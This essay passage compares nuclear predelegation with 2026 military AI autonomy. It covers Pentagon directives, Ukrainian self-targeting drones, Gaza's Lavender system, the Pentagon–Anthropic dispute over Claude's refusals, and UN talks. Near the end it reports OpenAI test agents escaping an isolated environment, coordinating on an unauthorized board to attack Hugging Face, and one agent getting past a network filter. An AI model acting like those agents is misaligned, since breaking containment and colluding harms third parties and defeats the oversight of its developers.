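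The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields an autonomous weapon. It does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does. The 2012 text exempted weapons from the senior review if they defended crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", a person supervised them, and they did not select people as targets. The Patriot fits this exemption. The deputy secretary could also waive the review for an urgent military need.

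Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact could attack only targets a human operator had already selected, whereas Eisenhower's commanders gained authority when they lost contact. That counts against the prediction, although the Pentagon wrote the rule when its drones flew mostly where nobody could jam them.

In 2023 the Department of Defense revised the directive and presented the new version as a sign of its transparency. The original had exempted supervised weapons that defend people aboard a ship or inside a base, and the revision added those that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The exemption had widened, as predicted, but the Pentagon published the change.

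The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

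Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident, because an ally that suffered one could close its bases to American forces. His concern is reasonable, since the Patriot accidents happened without any enemy interference.

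The clearest case of quiet loosening is the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, which was revised in April without an announcement, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently start each action, but it foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's passages on AI autonomy are about the future and the official was talking about the present. The unannounced revision and the appeal to speed both match the nuclear precedent, but this document is unclassified and the press had it within about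 two months, whereas Eisenhower's general instructions stayed secret for about four decades.

The Pentagon is also building an organization around these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the officials in charge had set the next deadlines.

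Oversight has not grown as quickly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by GAO, Congress's auditors, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

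A Senate committee put rules for autonomous weapons in its draft defense bill, but the House version has fewer and the outcome is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Legislative text catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defense secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver under the directive, including the reasons and expected duration, whereas no comparable requirement covered Eisenhower's authorizations.

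### Drones that lose their operators

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam the radio signals that guide drones and the satellite signals drones use to navigate. Losing contact is common there, as Ellsberg said it was for American bases in the Pacific.

Drone makers have responded in two ways. In the simpler one, the pilot picks a target on a screen and software keeps the drone aimed at it if the signal drops on the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. A person still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the signal is lost.

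The second method leaves many more decisions to software. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes the Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian forces launch toward a general area more than 100 miles away. Its software, trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, then finds and tracks targets by itself. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defense publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them. Jamming is less likely to stop the drone because it does not depend on a pilot's signal.

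A Hornet's operators decide in advance where it may search for targets and what it may attack, and its software controls the rest. As predicted, this is predelegation with a machine in the commander's place. The conditions are far looser than Eisenhower's, because his commanders had to try to reach the president, while the Hornet's software has no human to contact.

Nobody has published a reliable share of strikes that software completes alone. The most recent figure covers drones in general. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said in September that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, but it gives an idea of how many attacks would change if software took over whenever a signal failed.

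Ukrainian specialists still want drones to have an operator. One told the news agency UNN, for its article *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone sent 200 kilometers on its own could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians, so a person should first guide it to the target area. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, explained that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation. It could match a military truck to a stored image without recognizing that the truck is carrying prisoners.

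Militaries can also respond to jamming by protecting the pilot's link to the drone instead of delegating decisions to it. Ukrainian and Russian units fly drones that trail a long optical fiber, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fiber limits the drone's range but keeps the pilot in control until impact. During the Cold War, the United States used both approaches, authorizing commanders to act alone and building flying command posts to carry the president's orders.

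### Seconds for each target

Having to make many decisions can leave less room for human judgment, even when no missile is on its way. Nuclear command offers little precedent for this, because a president would expect to make only one decision.

The best-known case is Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the officers knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. They also said commanders had approved the general use of its lists after checking a sample of several hundred names, and had set in advance how many civilian deaths were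 acceptable in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It said that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and their accounts describe certain units in the first weeks of the war. But the accounts agree on the main points, and the denial concerns what the rules required more than how long officers spent on each target.

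If the account is right, commanders decided in advance how far to trust the list and how many civilians a strike could kill, and the officer's 20 seconds on each name added little. At that rate, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, or about nine people working for a year, and an army at war could have found nine people. The officers were fast because commanders wanted many strikes quickly, whereas in launch on warning a missile's flight time sets the limit.

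The evidence about the 2026 war with Iran is thinner. US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long officers took to approve each target, because many work at once and planners had probably chosen a large share of the targets long before. The Pentagon used AI there mainly for analysis and planning, and its denial that AI selects targets covers this war too. A strike on an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and no public evidence connects the choice of that target to AI. The April targeting doctrine has new material on avoiding civilian harm, but the Joint Staff described the revision as the result of several years' work, so it is doubtful evidence that a scare led to tighter controls.

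The next table puts these arrangements in the terms used earlier for nuclear weapons.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what evidence | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | The crew that turns the mode on | Before the attack | The computer's classification | Seconds |
| Drone that finishes its attack when jammed | The pilot who picked the target | Before the signal drops | The drone's camera | Seconds or minutes |
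| Hornet sent to search an area | Those who choose the area and the kind of target | At launch | The software's match with stored images | The length of the flight |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | Commanders in general terms, an officer for each strike | Weeks before, then case by case | Mostly the system's rating | About 20 seconds |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest dispute over the rules themselves has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the following account, based on Anthropic's court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance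 of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which kept defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Washington Post reported in February, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile aimed at the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied that he had said this, and said it had already agreed to missile-defense uses. Defenders of advance authority have long relied on examples like this, in which an attack leaves no time to ask permission. The case for automation is strongest in missile defense, where the danger of killing people by mistake is fairly small, but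 the disputed restriction covered much more than missile defense.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the designations were made under different laws. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers a risk from "any person", which the judges held requires no hostile intent.

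The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) resembles the Air Force's argument against Major Hering. The judges found that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. During an overseas operation, a contract dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. A tool that might refuse threatens the "always" requirement that valid orders be carried out, as did a missile officer who wanted to know whether his order was lawful.

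Coded locks on nuclear weapons posed the same threat, and the military resisted them for years. But the government controlled those codes, whereas Anthropic is a private company that sets its own restrictions. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. Anthropic also has a good argument, because "all lawful uses" is a weak limit when there is so little law on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the president had ordered it to do so.

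The parties may not mean the same thing by the disputed words. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon's definition includes both a Patriot in automatic mode and a Hornet.

The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government openly demanded a general permission rather than a narrow or secret exception, which counts against the third row of the prediction.

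On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

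### The UN weapons talks

Governments have pledged human control over nuclear use but have no treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The latest conference, in Geneva, ended early on 21 November 2026.

Before the talks began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's, says Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks. It also lists Ukraine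 among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. That is striking, because Ukraine's army uses Hornet drones that find their own targets. Ukraine may expect the rules to bind Russia more than itself, or may think its own drones would comply.

The compromise gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the compromise lacks a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

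A ban of that kind would allow Patriots in automatic mode and perhaps drones that attack only vehicles. This resembles Eisenhower's distinction between defending the skies and retaliating against a country. Negotiators may find it the easiest line to draw, but weapons that target trucks will also kill the soldiers riding in them.

### Code, pledges and pauses

Software companies face a milder version of the problem seen in Gaza because AI can write code faster than people can review it, which He and colleagues took up in July 2026. A team can hire reviewers, slow down, check only samples or let another program do the checking. The Pentagon's official policy is to keep people reviewing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that treats AI-written code as unverified. The code must pass the same or similar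 review as code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. The rule has no exception for urgency, which goes against the prediction. GAO could usefully check in a year whether reviewers have time to do more than click "approve".

Anthropic's own safety policy fits the prediction badly in another way. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month as the newspaper report about the missile question. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason resembles Nitze's view that the United States might "be forced" into launch on warning, since both arguments rested on a rival's progress. But Anthropic publicly replaced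 a general promise with a conditional one, while Eisenhower kept the general rule and secretly added exceptions that were uncovered decades later.

OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 is the best evidence for the row on scares. The company was testing its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on hacking problems in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

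The company then resumed, and in early September it began releasing its new flagship model. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models in any setting where those models could use outside tools. By the end of the month it had shelved the public release of the next version.

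The Pentagon had a similar setback in 1980, when a faulty chip set off false alarms soon after NORAD had promised there would be no repetition. In both cases people fixed the fault they had found and then met a different one. OpenAI went further than the Pentagon by pausing training as well as making repairs. This was easier for OpenAI, because a pause in training costs money and may help a competitor, whereas Pentagon officials believed that standing down the missiles might invite an attack. Outsiders also learned of the July attack from Hugging Face within days, which made it harder for OpenAI to handle the matter quietly. The incident supports the prediction that controls tighten after a scare, but not that they stay tight.

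### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas armies use AI every day, so the comparison is too gloomy in one respect. Officials had too few serious alarms to learn from experience how often a false one would end in a launch. Anyone with access to the records can count how often a drone hits the wrong vehicle, and engineers can test a change within weeks. Constant use could also produce the scares that lead to tighter human control. But it makes errors ordinary, and after enough friendly-fire accidents a commander may come to accept them as routine, which no president could do with a nuclear launch.

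Because each error is smaller in scale, decisions about AI weapons and agents get less scrutiny than nuclear predelegation did. Eisenhower spent two years on a document for six or seven readers because a mistake could have destroyed the country. No president reads the list of objects that a drone's software may attack. Junior officials will make most of these decisions, many of them in contracts and software settings that no lawyer reviews.

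The number of states and people involved is a more serious difficulty. Only a few American commanders had nuclear authority, so Johnson could narrow it for all of them by approving a new set of orders. Drones are cheap, factories in many countries build them, and anyone can copy the software. The nuclear record may help explain how control loosens, but it may be a poor guide to how governments regain it. The three countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva include two of the largest military powers, and a treaty among the rest would not restrain them.

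Engineers could put a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon because the government owned and guarded every weapon. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has something close to a lock, since it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. The June memorandum is meant to take that power away from vendors. A model that anyone can download has no lock. Builders can still limit a weapon physically, with a timer that disarms it or a boundary it cannot cross, and those limits work even without radio contact.

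Pressures other than lost links and short warning may also explain much of the move toward autonomy. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and autonomous drones need fewer pilots. Companies want contracts, and commanders want what their rivals have. If these are the main causes, armies would adopt autonomous weapons even with perfect communications and plenty of time, and fiber-guided drones would be a passing phase.

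Scharre begins *Army of None* with Petrov's false alarm and asks what a machine would have done in his place. He answers that it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The most important difference between the nuclear cases and AI is that every known nuclear arrangement that moved authority away from the leader, apart from Perimeter, gave it to another person, and even Perimeter had a crew. Nuclear history can therefore suggest when people will hand a decision over, but it provides almost no evidence about how well software will make it. In the Patriot's case, both the software and the crew got it wrong.
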